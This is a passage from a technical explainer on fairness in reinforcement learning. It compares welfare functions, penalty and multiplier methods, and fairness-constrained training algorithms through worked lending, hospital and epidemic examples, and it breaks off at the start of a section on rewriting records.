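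Like the earlier face-recognition work, both studies use reinforcement learning to train classifiers, and neither deals with decisions that change people. Yang and colleagues point out that a prediction does not determine which patient comes next, so they linked the two artificially by ending a training run whenever the model misclassified a patient from the rarer class.

Fixed weights can also become outdated when a policy changes the people it affects. If extra lending helps group B catch up with group A and then overtake it, the weights still favour B until someone changes them.

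### Welfare functions and levelling down

A welfare function avoids this problem because its weights change with the groups' results. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the bank can choose among three policies that give members of A and B average benefits of (10, 4), (6, 6) and (4, 4).

| Benefits to A and B | Total | Return gap | Benefit of the worse-off group | Gini score, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
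|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 14 | 6 | 4 | 5.8 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Among three policies that give groups A and B returns of (10, 4), (6, 6) and (4, 4), maximising the total return selects the first. The other two both have a return gap of zero, although both groups are better off with (6, 6) than with (4, 4). A bank that moves from (10, 4) to (4, 4) is levelling down, because A loses 6 and B gains nothing. An advertising platform could also level down by showing a housing advert to fewer people in the favoured group.

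The *max-min* function scores a policy by how much its worse-off group benefits, so it selects (6, 6). Some researchers train language models with a similar objective. But max-min gives (10, 4) and (4, 4) the same score, so it does not discourage levelling down when (6, 6) is unavailable.

The *generalised Gini function*, which the economist John Weymark studied in 1981, sorts the benefits from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first policy scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. Levelling down always lowers the score, because the better-off group's weight is above zero. Moving a unit of benefit from the better-off group to the worse-off group raises the score if the gap is larger than one unit.

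For two groups, this score equals half the total minus a fifth of the gap. A common shortcut is to subtract λ times the gap from the total. If λ is between 0 and 1, this ranks policies as some Gini function would, and at exactly 1 it ranks them as max-min does. Above 1, the system can improve its score by levelling down. With λ = 1.5, for example, moving from (10, 4) to (4, 4) raises the score from 14 − 9 = 5 to 8, although the first group loses and the second gains nothing.

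*Alpha-fairness* is another family of welfare functions. It sums u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the groups, where u is a group's benefit. When α = 1, it sums the logarithm of u instead. At α = 0 it equals the total benefit, and as α grows it approaches max-min. In the example, (10, 4) scores higher than (6, 6) until α reaches about 1.5. Alpha-fairness with α = 1, known as Nash welfare, ranks policies by the product of the benefits, which is 40 for (10, 4) and 36 for (6, 6).

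When α is 1 or more, alpha-fairness requires positive benefits, which makes it awkward to use for lending. In the earlier return-gap example, the average benefit in B was −0.10, which has no logarithm. Adding a constant to make every benefit positive can change the ranking. At α = 2, (6, 6) ranks above (10, 4), but adding 10 to every benefit reverses the order, so that (20, 14) ranks above (16, 16). The Gini function gives the same ranking whatever constant the designer adds.

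Welfare functions can also select compromises that no fixed weights would. Suppose a fourth policy gives A and B benefits of (4, 10). Fixed weights select (10, 4) if they favour A and (4, 10) if they favour B. With equal weights of 0.5, both policies score 7 and (6, 6) scores only 6. The Gini function gives the two unequal policies 5.8 each, so it selects (6, 6).

### Why the training has to change

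*Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) introduced the Gini function as an objective for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and adapted three standard algorithms to it, including PPO. The adapted PPO keeps a separate estimate of the return for each group and combines the groups' advantages using the Gini weights. Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 for A and −1 for B, and B is currently worse off. Its combined advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so the policy becomes less likely to choose it. Ordinary training would add the two advantages to get +1 and make the action more likely. In their benchmark tests, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer report better fairness and performance than the leading methods of the time.

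Ordinary reinforcement learning can plan one step at a time because it adds up rewards, so what people have already received does not affect which action will add the most from now on. With a welfare function, past rewards can change which action is best. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. Suppose the last decision of a run gives one unit to either A or B. If A has received 10 so far and B has received 2, giving the unit to B produces a Gini score of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, while giving it to A produces 4.7. If the earlier totals were reversed, the unit should go to A. The applicants and the bank's finances could be identical in both cases, so a policy that looks only at the current state cannot make the right choice in both.

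The remedy is to add each group's running total to the state and to reward each action by the increase in welfare it causes. These increases add up to the final welfare score, so a standard algorithm can maximise that score. However, this makes the learning problem much larger. If each of two running totals can take 100 values, the number of states grows by a factor of up to 10,000.

Maximizing a welfare function may also require a policy that chooses at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness. If the bank tosses a coin to choose between the policies that give (10, 4) and (4, 10), each group receives 7 on average. The Gini score is then 7.0, higher than that of any of the four policies alone.

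Whether the coin toss is fair depends on how often the bank repeats it. If the bank tosses the coin for every loan, each group will end up with close to 7. If it tosses once and keeps the chosen policy for ten years, one group gets 10 and the other gets 4. The Gini score of the average benefits is 7.0, but the average of the Gini scores for the two possible outcomes is 5.8. A designer has to decide which to maximise.

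This choice explains why two results about *stationary* policies, which depend only on the current state, seem to conflict. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) prove that such policies are enough to find fair solutions when the objective is the welfare of average returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers the average welfare of individual runs, and gives an example in which the expected Nash welfare of stationary policies shrinks to zero as the number of users grows.

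For example, suppose a clinic has ten appointments for ten patients and picks a patient at random each time, ignoring earlier picks. This looks fair on average, with one appointment per patient, but the chance that everyone gets one in a given run is only 0.036%. In all other runs, at least one patient gets none, so the product of the benefits is zero. A clinic that kept a record could give each patient one appointment in every run. The 2022 paper's algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, therefore tracks what each user has received and chooses the action that maximizes welfare, calculated from each user's past rewards plus expected future rewards.

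### Adjusting a policy after training

Retraining a large system can be expensive, so the 2026 paper on inference-time alignment leaves the trained policy unchanged and adjusts its choices while it is in use. A second, smaller network called QFair estimates how much each action will add to welfare, given the state and the running totals. It learns from runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. At each decision, the system multiplies the original probability of each action by exp(λ × QFair's score) and rescales the results so they add to 1.

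Suppose the original policy gives the next available loan to an applicant from A with probability 90% and to one from B with probability 10%, and QFair is higher for B. The method standardises the scores to mean zero and variance one, so with only two actions they are +1 and −1, and a trivial difference in welfare has the same effect as a large one. With λ = 1, B's probability rises to 45%, and with λ = 2 it rises to 86%. If the original policy had chosen B only 0.1% of the time, λ = 2 would raise that to just 5%.

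Siddique and colleagues tested the method on simulated environments with no people in them. In one, a manager protects sea otters and the abalones they eat. The adjusted policies kept the rarer species at higher numbers than either the original policies or policies trained on the Gini function, and their total reward remained competitive. In another, an agent collects four crops that grow back at different speeds, and the results were much less encouraging:

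| Policy | Total reward | Reward from the least-collected crop | Reward from the most-collected crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, adjusted after training | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment increased the total but did almost nothing for the least-collected crop, probably because the original policy moved towards that crop too rarely for a change in probabilities to help. Training on the Gini function did help that crop, but it reduced the total by 31%. It was also unreliable, leaving the least-collected crop with 0.05 or less when used with the two other algorithms in the experiment.

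The paper's theory also has a gap. The paper argues that maximising average welfare cannot guarantee fairness, so it aims to maximise the welfare of average returns, but its running-total method maximises average welfare. In the coin-toss example, the welfare of average returns is 7.0 and the average welfare is 5.8, so the method would select (6, 6) and miss the policy that best meets the stated goal.

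A bank would also face a practical obstacle, because the method has to observe each group's rewards while the policy is running and the bank may not know for years whether a loan helped the borrower. FairDICE also uses a welfare function, but it learns from stored records, so it does not need to act on people during training.

### Who sets the weights?

The weights in a Gini function set how much one group should give up for another. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one unit for the worse-off group counts as much as 2.33 units for the better-off group. In a move from (10, 4) to (6, 6), A loses 4 units and B gains 2, so (6, 6) scores higher only if the larger weight is above two-thirds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (10, 4) scores higher. Data cannot show which weights are right, but people without mathematical training can say how large a loss to one group they would accept for a given gain to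 the other.

Group size complicates that question. If A has 900 members and B has 100, then moving from (10, 4) to (6, 6) means A loses 3,600 units of benefit and B gains 200. A Gini function that uses group averages still selects (6, 6). The designer could instead apply the function to individuals, which would give a small group less influence. If the population is split into more groups, a policy might give up a large amount of total benefit to help a group of ten people.

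The standard Gini function treats all parties alike and gives the largest weight to whoever has least. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) extends it to cases in which some users are entitled to preferential treatment. A hospital might give priority to emergency patients. Someone has to decide who is entitled to priority, and a bank deciding alone could favor its most profitable customers.

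Preferences can also be unknown or change after training. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) argue in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a single policy trained with fixed welfare weights is inadequate in such cases and that decision-makers need a varied set of policies.

FAReL, the framework by Cimpean and colleagues that lets people choose among trained policies, provides such a set without a welfare function. It treats the reward and each fairness measure as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. One neural network learns all of these policies. Its inputs are the current state, the number of steps left and a target for each objective, and it learns from earlier runs which actions led to totals like those targets. A manager can ask for a different balance by changing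 the targets.

The researchers tested FAReL on a simulated employer that builds a team of 100 from Belgian applicants. The highest reward they found was about 46.5. Policies trained only for demographic parity between men and women earned at least roughly three-quarters less, since parity gives the employer no reason to choose good candidates. The main experiment combined the reward with one measure of group fairness and one of fairness to similar individuals. The highest-reward policy in that experiment earned 17.1 units (37%) less than the 46.5 maximum, but it roughly halved the inconsistency between decisions about similar applicants, compared with a policy trained only for reward.

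Cimpean and colleagues describe the loss of reward as minor, which is hard to reconcile with a 37% loss. Some of the loss may come from the difficulty of learning many policies at once. The gaps between men and women were already small when the employer trained only for reward, so group fairness itself probably reduced reward only slightly in this simulation.

Choosing from a set of finished policies also has risks. FAReL's fairness measures are all differences in treatment, so they permit levelling down, where one group is treated worse and the other gains nothing. The reward may not reveal this because it reflects the employer's interests, so the people choosing should also see how much each group receives. A bank could also choose the policy it finds most profitable and then claim it chose the matching weights on principle. To prevent this, it could involve borrowers' representatives in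 agreeing on an acceptable trade-off between the groups before training, and publish the results for other weights alongside those for the weights it chose.

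## Training a policy under fairness constraints

A bank that does not want to choose weights for its groups can instead set a limit on the gap between them. Training then looks for the policy that earns the bank the most without exceeding the limit:

maximise J(π) subject to |J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ ε.

Here J(π) is the bank's return under policy π, J_A and J_B are the average benefits to members of the two groups, and ε is the limit. Wen, Bastani and Topcu's *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) presents an early version of this approach, which requires the average total rewards of majority and minority members to be equal within a tolerance. The same technique works for equal opportunity.

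### How a limit becomes a penalty

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they cannot use the limit directly. The usual solution is to subtract a penalty from the return:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (gap − ε).

The *multiplier* λ sets the penalty for each unit of gap. After each round of training, the software measures the gap and changes the multiplier to

max(0, λ + η × (gap − ε)),

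where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the gap is above the limit and falls when the gap is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint.

Suppose the most profitable policy leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, and narrowing the gap to g points costs the bank (20 − g)²/10 units of profit. For a given multiplier λ, the best policy has a gap of 20 − 5λ points, or zero if λ is above 4. The bank sets a limit of 5 points and starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1.

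| Round | Multiplier | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 6.88 |

The excess over 5 points halves in each round, and the multiplier settles at 3.

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess that number. If the bank fixes λ at 1, the gap is still 15 points. If it chooses 4, the gap disappears, but the bank loses 40 units of profit when losing 22.5 would have met its limit. A good guess can also become outdated. If the economy changes so that the most profitable policy has a gap of 30 points, retraining with λ fixed at 3 leaves a gap of 15, whereas an adjustable multiplier would rise to 5 and bring the gap back within the limit.

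Xu and colleagues use a fixed penalty in ELBERT-PO, their training method for the long-term benefit rate. The penalty, which is subtracted from the return, is α times the square of the gap. In a simulation of inspectors looking for incidents, each increase in α reduced the gap by less than the one before. Larger values also slowed learning but slightly raised the reward. The diminishing effect on the gap is expected, because a squared penalty weakens as the gap closes. In the bank example, α = 0.3 gives a gap of 5 points, and doubling α only reduces it to 2.9.

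A limit on the gap between groups can force levelling down, in which one group loses and no group gains. If the only available policies give groups A and B benefits of (10, 4) and (4, 4), a limit below 6 rules out (10, 4). A small fixed penalty would have kept that policy, but a multiplier keeps rising while the gap exceeds the limit. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) adds a separate reward for raising the groups' qualifications, alongside rewards for the decision-maker's utility and for a smaller gap. With suitable settings, the method is guaranteed to respect a "no-harm" principle.

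The theory behind multipliers is also less reliable with neural networks. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), which applies an adjustable multiplier to teams of software agents, notes that training with neural networks may find a policy that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. It therefore tests whether the policy meets the constraint.

### Penalising the reward or the advantage

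A designer can subtract the penalty from the reward or from the advantage, the estimate that tells the algorithm which actions to make more likely. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, argue against changing the reward, because the weights are hard to justify and the system may learn to exploit them. Their algorithm, A-PPO, changes the advantage A to

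β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁),

where Δₜ is the current gap, Δₜ₊₁ is the gap after the action, and ω is the gap the designer tolerates. The last term applies only when Δₜ is above ω. The designer still has to choose three weights, so A-PPO does not avoid the problem of justifying them.

Suppose the gap is 0.10, the tolerated gap is 0.05 and all the weights are 1. Approving an applicant has an advantage of 0.04 and would widen the gap to 0.12, so its adjusted advantage is 0.04 − 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.03. Denying the applicant has an advantage of −0.04 and would leave the gap unchanged, so its adjusted advantage is −0.09. Both actions receive the penalty of 0.05. In a basic policy-gradient update, a penalty that is the same for every action cancels out on average, so only the 0.02 discourages approval. (PPO's clipping makes the cancellation inexact.)

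Yu, Qin and colleagues compared A-PPO with a version of PPO that had the penalty in its reward. A-PPO was clearly better when an agent had to divide six inspectors among ten sites. Its lead was smaller in lending, and the two methods were equally fair in a simulated epidemic. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every update within the limit. CPO was as fair as A-PPO in the inspector task but took two to three times as long to train. In the lending simulation, it was among the fairest methods but did not make a profit.

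When Xu and colleagues repeated the lending experiment, ELBERT-PO reached a gap of 0.02, more than 75% below A-PPO's. They attribute A-PPO's weakness to looking only one step ahead. A-PPO penalizes a decision that widens the gap today, even if it narrows the gap for years afterwards. ELBERT-PO estimates how each decision affects all of a group's future approvals and applications, so it can account for the later improvement.

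These lending results depend on information that no bank has, because calculating A-PPO's gap requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. A-PPO is a version of POCAR. In an earlier test, POCAR left a large gap until the researchers gave it every applicant's true ability to repay.

### Correcting decisions with F-PPO

Hu and colleagues treat short-term and long-term fairness as separate problems. Their algorithm, F-PPO, adds two components to PPO. *Action massaging* changes some of the policy's decisions to keep the short-term gap small, and *advantage regularisation* encourages decisions that bring the groups' credit scores closer together.

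The policy first draws a decision at random from its own probabilities. The software then uses recent decisions (300 in the lending experiment) to calculate the short-term gap that each possible decision would produce. It switches to the decision with the smallest gap, provided the policy rates that decision about as highly as the one it drew.

Suppose the policy gives an applicant from B a 46% chance of approval and a 54% chance of denial, and draws a denial. The two probabilities differ by 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, so the software may change the decision. Among recent qualified applicants, the bank has approved 40 of 50 in A and 34 of 50 in B. This applicant is also qualified, so approval would raise B's rate to 35 of 51, 11.4 points below A's, while denial would leave it 13.3 points below. The software therefore approves the loan. If the policy had given approval only a 40% chance,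 the difference would have been 0.2 and the software would have kept the denial.

The same rule can hurt people in A. If the next qualified applicant came from A and the policy narrowly favoured approval, approving the loan would leave a gap of 11.8 points, and denying it would leave a gap of 9.8. The software would therefore deny the loan, although nobody in B would gain.

In the lending experiment, the threshold is zero for the first 17 rounds, then rises to about 0.7 by round 100 and 0.99 by round 350. Hu and colleagues present it as a way to change only decisions the policy is unsure about, but by round 350 the software can overturn a decision that the policy was 99% sure of. Much of F-PPO's short-term fairness in lending may therefore come from these corrections, which again require knowing who would repay.

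PPO then trains the policy on the corrected decisions as if the policy had made them. If approving the applicant from B turns out well, the policy becomes more likely to approve similar people without correction.

The long-term component measures how far apart the groups' credit scores are, using the Wasserstein distance, before and after each decision. It multiplies the change by a fixed weight and adds the result to the advantage, but only if the short-term gap points the same way:

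| Short-term gap | Scores move closer | Scores move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Bonus | No change |
| Above the limit | No change | Penalty |

With a limit of 0.05 and a weight of 1, a decision that reduces the distance from 0.60 to 0.57 earns a bonus of 0.03 if the short-term gap is 0.04, but no bonus if the gap is 0.114, as in the massaging example. When the two goals conflict, F-PPO leaves the original advantage unchanged, so the bank's profit determines what the policy learns. Scores can therefore move further apart without penalty as long as the short-term gap stays small. Like A-PPO, F-PPO compares only the current step with the next.

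### Three simulations

Hu and colleagues compared F-PPO with ordinary PPO and A-PPO in three simulations. In the first, a bank makes loans. In the second, an agent divides its attention among several locations, where short-term fairness means equal attention and long-term fairness means equal incident rates. In the third, an agent vaccinates one person at a time in a social network with two communities. Short-term fairness is measured by comparing the communities' vaccinations per new infection, and long-term fairness by comparing their health.

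| Simulation | Short-term gap | Long-term gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | F-PPO and A-PPO below 0.1, PPO much higher | F-PPO smallest and shrinking, A-PPO largest and growing | Similar for all |
| Attention | A-PPO smallest, F-PPO fairly small | F-PPO smallest, A-PPO among the largest | F-PPO high, A-PPO among the lowest |
| Epidemic | A-PPO smallest, F-PPO well below PPO | F-PPO smallest | A-PPO lowest |

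The lending result shows that the gap between groups can widen under an equal-opportunity rule, as it did earlier under demographic parity. Suppose the bank again satisfies equal opportunity by lending to 60 of every 100 applicants in A and 30 of every 100 in B, and every borrower repays. If each repaid loan adds 10 points to the borrower's credit score, the average score rises by 6 points in A and 3 in B, so the gap widens by 3 points.

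F-PPO had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only one of the three methods trained to reduce the long-term gap. A-PPO's results also vary between studies. In the epidemic simulation by Yu, Qin and colleagues, it earned about as much reward as any other method, but in Hu and colleagues' version it earned the least. The two versions differed in their details, and developers usually have more practice tuning their own method.

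Lear and Zhang, two members of the same research group, later developed a different method. It penalizes the squared gap between groups in how much their credit scores improve, using a fixed weight. They tested it in three versions of the lending simulation, with repayment rates estimated from real loan data. It left smaller gaps in improvement than PPO, A-PPO or the long-term component of F-PPO, and its profits were fairly competitive. They did not compare it with the full F-PPO.

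Equal improvement preserves any initial gap between the groups, so Lear and Zhang also offer a version that counts this gap. They assume that both groups had the same scores in an earlier period, and treat A's head start as an improvement A has already received. If A starts 100 points ahead, B must gain 100 points more than A to bring the measure to zero. This version also brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the rival methods.

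### Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, combine a penalty for past inequality with one for expected inequality. Their algorithm, Fair-PPO, subtracts a multiple of

α × |gap in past rewards| + β × |gap in predicted future rewards|

from the PPO objective. If one group received 12 in the last run and the other received 8, and the system predicts 6 and 5 for the future, then α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give a penalty of 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. All the weights stay fixed during training.

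The past gap in the formula is already a fixed number when the algorithm updates the policy, so subtracting it does not by itself show which actions to change. The predicted gap comes from the network that estimates future rewards, and that network could reduce the penalty by predicting equal rewards that never arrive. An engineer should check that the gap in actual rewards also falls.

La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three software agents send patients to wards, assign escorts to people with impaired mobility, and move doctors between wards. The fairness measure compares the rewards of patients with and without impairments. They compared Fair-PPO with FEN, which has a controller that switches between efficient and fair behaviour, and SOTO, which combines a self-interested policy with one that maximises a welfare function.

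| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards | Sent to the best ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 19.7% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 27.6% |

The fairest version reduced the gap by 22% compared with PPO, but it treated 35% fewer patients, and patients waited slightly longer for an escort (4.07 minutes compared with 3.94). The lower gap may reflect levelling down, because a hospital that treats fewer people has less benefit to distribute unequally. Another version had a slightly larger gap than PPO. SOTO's gap was 71% larger than the fairest version's, but SOTO treated three and a half times as many patients. To choose between SOTO and the fairest version, a hospital would need to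 know how many patients with impairments each one treated.

Fair-PPO did better in a game in which agents grow and eat berries and half of them can move only every other turn. With several settings, it produced smaller gaps than PPO, usually with a lower total reward, and its results were similar to SOTO's. Agents trained with the fairest settings spent more time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, and less time eating. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate berries until the supply ran out.

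### Keeping the limit while learning

The methods described so far learn in a simulator, where an unfair decision hurts nobody. A system that learns from real customers needs to stay within the fairness limit from the beginning. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is possible under certain conditions. Its algorithm limits the gap in return between every pair of groups.

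The algorithm needs a starting policy that the bank already knows to be fair, meaning that the gap in return between groups, ε₀, is strictly below the limit ε. As data accumulate, the algorithm estimates each group's return under other policies, with a margin of uncertainty. It calculates the worst-case gap between two groups by subtracting the lowest plausible return for one from the highest plausible return for the other, and it uses a policy only if this gap is within the limit for every pair of groups.

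Suppose the limit is 1, and the algorithm estimates that a new policy would give A a return of 6.0 ± 0.5 and B a return of 5.6 ± 0.8. The estimated gap is only 0.4, but it could be as large as 6.5 − 4.8 = 1.7, so the algorithm does not use the policy. If more data narrow the estimates to 6.0 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 0.2, the largest plausible gap is 0.7, and the algorithm can use the policy. Among the policies it can use, the algorithm picks the one that could plausibly earn the bank the most. Until it has enough data to confirm that even the starting policy is fair, it keeps using that policy.

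Satija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy the algorithm uses exceeds the limit. They also bound the regret, meaning the reward the bank loses by not using the best fair policy from the beginning. Over K episodes, each covering one person's series of applications, the main part of this bound grows in proportion to √K. With a hundred times as many people, the bound on the total loss is about ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per person falls to about a tenth.

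This bound is very loose. With two groups, seven possible credit scores and ten decisions per person, one term alone is about 2.2 billion before constant and logarithmic factors, even with a margin of 1 between ε₀ and ε. A bank with a million customers could lose at most 10 million in the same units, so the bound puts no useful limit on its losses. The fairness guarantee still applies. A smaller margin makes learning slower. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to several tasks, and under its bound, halving a margin that is already below 1 can quadruple the number of episodes spent on the starting policy.

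The first customers' outcomes depend on the starting policy. For lending, Satija and colleagues suggest approving everyone. They define an applicant's benefit as receiving a loan, so this policy makes the gap between groups zero. But under the earlier assumptions about credit scores, a borrower with a 20% chance of repaying loses 14 points on average. The algorithm could therefore begin by harming the borrowers least likely to repay in both groups while staying within its fairness limit. A bank should check that its starting policy is good for applicants as well as equal between groups.

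In a lending simulation, the algorithm almost never broke the fairness limit, whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A similar method that ignored uncertainty lost very little reward but broke the limit many times.

The proof covers only problems with a limited number of states. It also assumes that people never change groups, which *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* lists as a common assumption in this field. That assumption fits ethnicity better than age. For larger problems, Satija and colleagues tested two versions of PPO with neural networks. One uses a multiplier, and the other finds the best policy within the fairness limit and then fits the network to it. In tests on simulated robots with different bodies, both versions stayed within a moderate limit that ordinary PPO exceeded.

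In a navigation task, the starting policy was unfair because small agents could use a short cut that was too narrow for large ones, so even random movement favoured them. Both methods began with a large gap between the two groups and later brought it within the limit, partly by delaying the small agents' progress until the large ones had learned to reach the goal. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can penalise the better-off group, and warn against using it where that would be inappropriate.

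### Learning how a population responds

A bank may not know how its decisions will change the people who apply later. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, by Yin, Raab and colleagues, treats the whole population as the state and a set of cut-offs, one for each group, as the action. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates how each choice of cut-offs affects long-term reward and fairness, and adds a bonus for uncertainty so that it tries unfamiliar cut-offs. After each episode, it raises the multiplier on fairness if its fairness estimate is below the target and lowers it otherwise.

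Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total lost reward and the total shortfall in fairness both grow no faster than √K over K episodes. This guarantee is weaker than Satija and colleagues' because it allows violations at any time. The shortfall is also a net figure. If the policy misses its fairness target by 10 in one episode and beats it by 10 in the next, the total is zero, even though the people treated unfairly in the first episode may not benefit from the second.

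The averages could also take a very long time to shrink. One experiment uses episodes of 100 steps, so if each step were a month of lending, 100 episodes would take more than 800 years. Yin and colleagues measure the reward lost in each episode starting from the population's condition when that episode begins, so their calculation leaves out any reward that later episodes lose because of lasting damage done earlier.

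The proof requires that some policy exceeds the fairness target by some margin, that the multiplier has a known upper bound, and that similar cut-offs have similar effects. It also requires a *linear MDP*, in which rewards and changes in the population are linear functions of a known set of features. In the experiments, a neural network estimated these features before L-UCBFair started learning. To estimate them, a bank would need data on how its population responds, although the method is meant for cases in which that response is unknown.

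Yin and colleagues also tested R-TD3, which has no such guarantee. It minimises

(1 − t/H) × loss + (t/H) × disparity

at each step t of an episode with H steps. Halfway through, loss and disparity count equally, and at the end only disparity counts. This weight rises on a schedule whether or not the policy is unfair, so the people affected early in an episode get the least protection.

In simulations, policies that considered only the current step led to unequal qualification rates between the two groups, even when they included a fairness penalty. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 led both groups to high rates. In one setting, accepting more people brought an immediate gain but lowered later qualification rates, and L-UCBFair learned to give up that gain. In another setting, R-TD3 had a lower average loss than L-UCBFair, although L-UCBFair is the method with the guarantee. The researchers point out that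 only a trial on real people could truly validate these methods, and that it would raise practical and ethical problems.

### Signs that a constraint is failing

An engineer should plot the multiplier as well as the gap, because a multiplier that keeps swinging may never produce a stable policy. In the example with a limit of 5 points, a step size of 0.1 brings the gap down smoothly. With a step size of 0.5, the gap in successive rounds is 20, 0, 0, 7.5, 1.3, 10.6, 0, 9.1, 0 and 11.4 points. It doesn't settle because the multiplier overshoots, stays high after the gap has closed, and then falls too far, so whether the final policy meets the limit depends on the round in which training stops.

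*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this instability is widely recognised even with a single multiplier, and that using a network to set a different multiplier for each state makes it worse. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that choosing the exact best multiplier for the current policy does not help either, because that multiplier jumps between its lowest and highest values. The simplest remedy is a smaller step size, but it prolongs the violations at the beginning. Another is a *PID controller*, borrowed from engineering, which also accounts for the current size of the gap and how quickly it is changing. The method in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and compensates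 for them, but it was tested only in simulation.

Averages can completely hide violations of the limit. In the oscillating example, the average gap approaches 5 points over many rounds, although the gap repeatedly rises to twice the limit. Similarly, if a finished policy favours A by 10 points in half of its simulated decades and B by 10 points in the other half, the two groups' expected returns are equal, so the return gap is zero. Yu, Qin and colleagues warn that constrained methods reduce violations only in expectation and over unlimited training, so a policy may still break the limit often when training ends. A bank should run the finished policy many times and report how often the gap exceeds the limit, and by how much.

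*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) reduces the problem by applying the limit at every time step instead of to the total. In its experiments, this produced smaller violations than competing methods for the same reward. Equal treatment can still widen the gap in scores, as A-PPO's lending result showed.

A gap can also return after the policy is released. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a score above 650, which includes 50% of the good borrowers in A and 47% of those in B. Then a large employer closes in an area where many members of B live, and the share of B's good borrowers who are approved falls to 38%. The gap has grown from 3 points to 12 under the same policy. The multiplier cannot correct this because it only affects training. Siddique and colleagues note that methods which build fairness into training usually require complete retraining when the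 requirements change.

A bank could keep training after release, but repayment data arrive slowly. With five-year loans, the multiplier would react partly to decisions made five years earlier, and that delay makes oscillation more likely. The bank can detect some changes sooner by comparing the groups' approval rates and credit scores every month, since neither requires waiting for repayment.

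## Learning a fair policy from past records

A bank that keeps training its software after release is experimenting on its customers. Such experiments may be unacceptable in medicine, credit and welfare, because someone could lose a treatment or a benefit just so that the software can learn from the result. Offline reinforcement learning avoids them by training only on existing records. Meta trained the controller for its housing adverts this way.

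A policy trained on past records can widen a gap already present in them. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied software that decides when to remind patients to collect a prescription. Women in the records collected theirs more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise the overall rate increased the difference. An engineer can correct the records before training, train for a welfare function instead of total reward, or test the finished policy before anyone uses it.

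### Would the decision have been the same?

PowerED, a trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids, shows why records may need correcting. Each week for 12 weeks, software used each patient's reported pain and opioid use to choose between a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call, and 20 minutes with a live counsellor. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions even though they are more sensitive to pain. Even without access to ethnicity, a policy would treat their low pain scores as low need and give them less time with counsellors.

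Deleting the attribute works even less well over many decisions. If people in one group also respond differently to each call, the difference between the groups' scores grows every week, and the policy uses those scores to make its next decision.

To extend *counterfactual fairness* to a sequence of decisions, Wang and colleagues require, at every step t and for every action a,

P(choose a at step t | history as it would be in group A) = P(choose a at step t | history as it would be in group B).

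The comparison changes everything in the history that group membership caused, such as reported scores, but keeps the person's past treatments and individual circumstances the same. As a result, a patient who missed live calls in earlier weeks because of their ethnicity gets no compensation. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that corrects for earlier unfair decisions, but it lowers the reward a policy can achieve.

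### Rewriting the records

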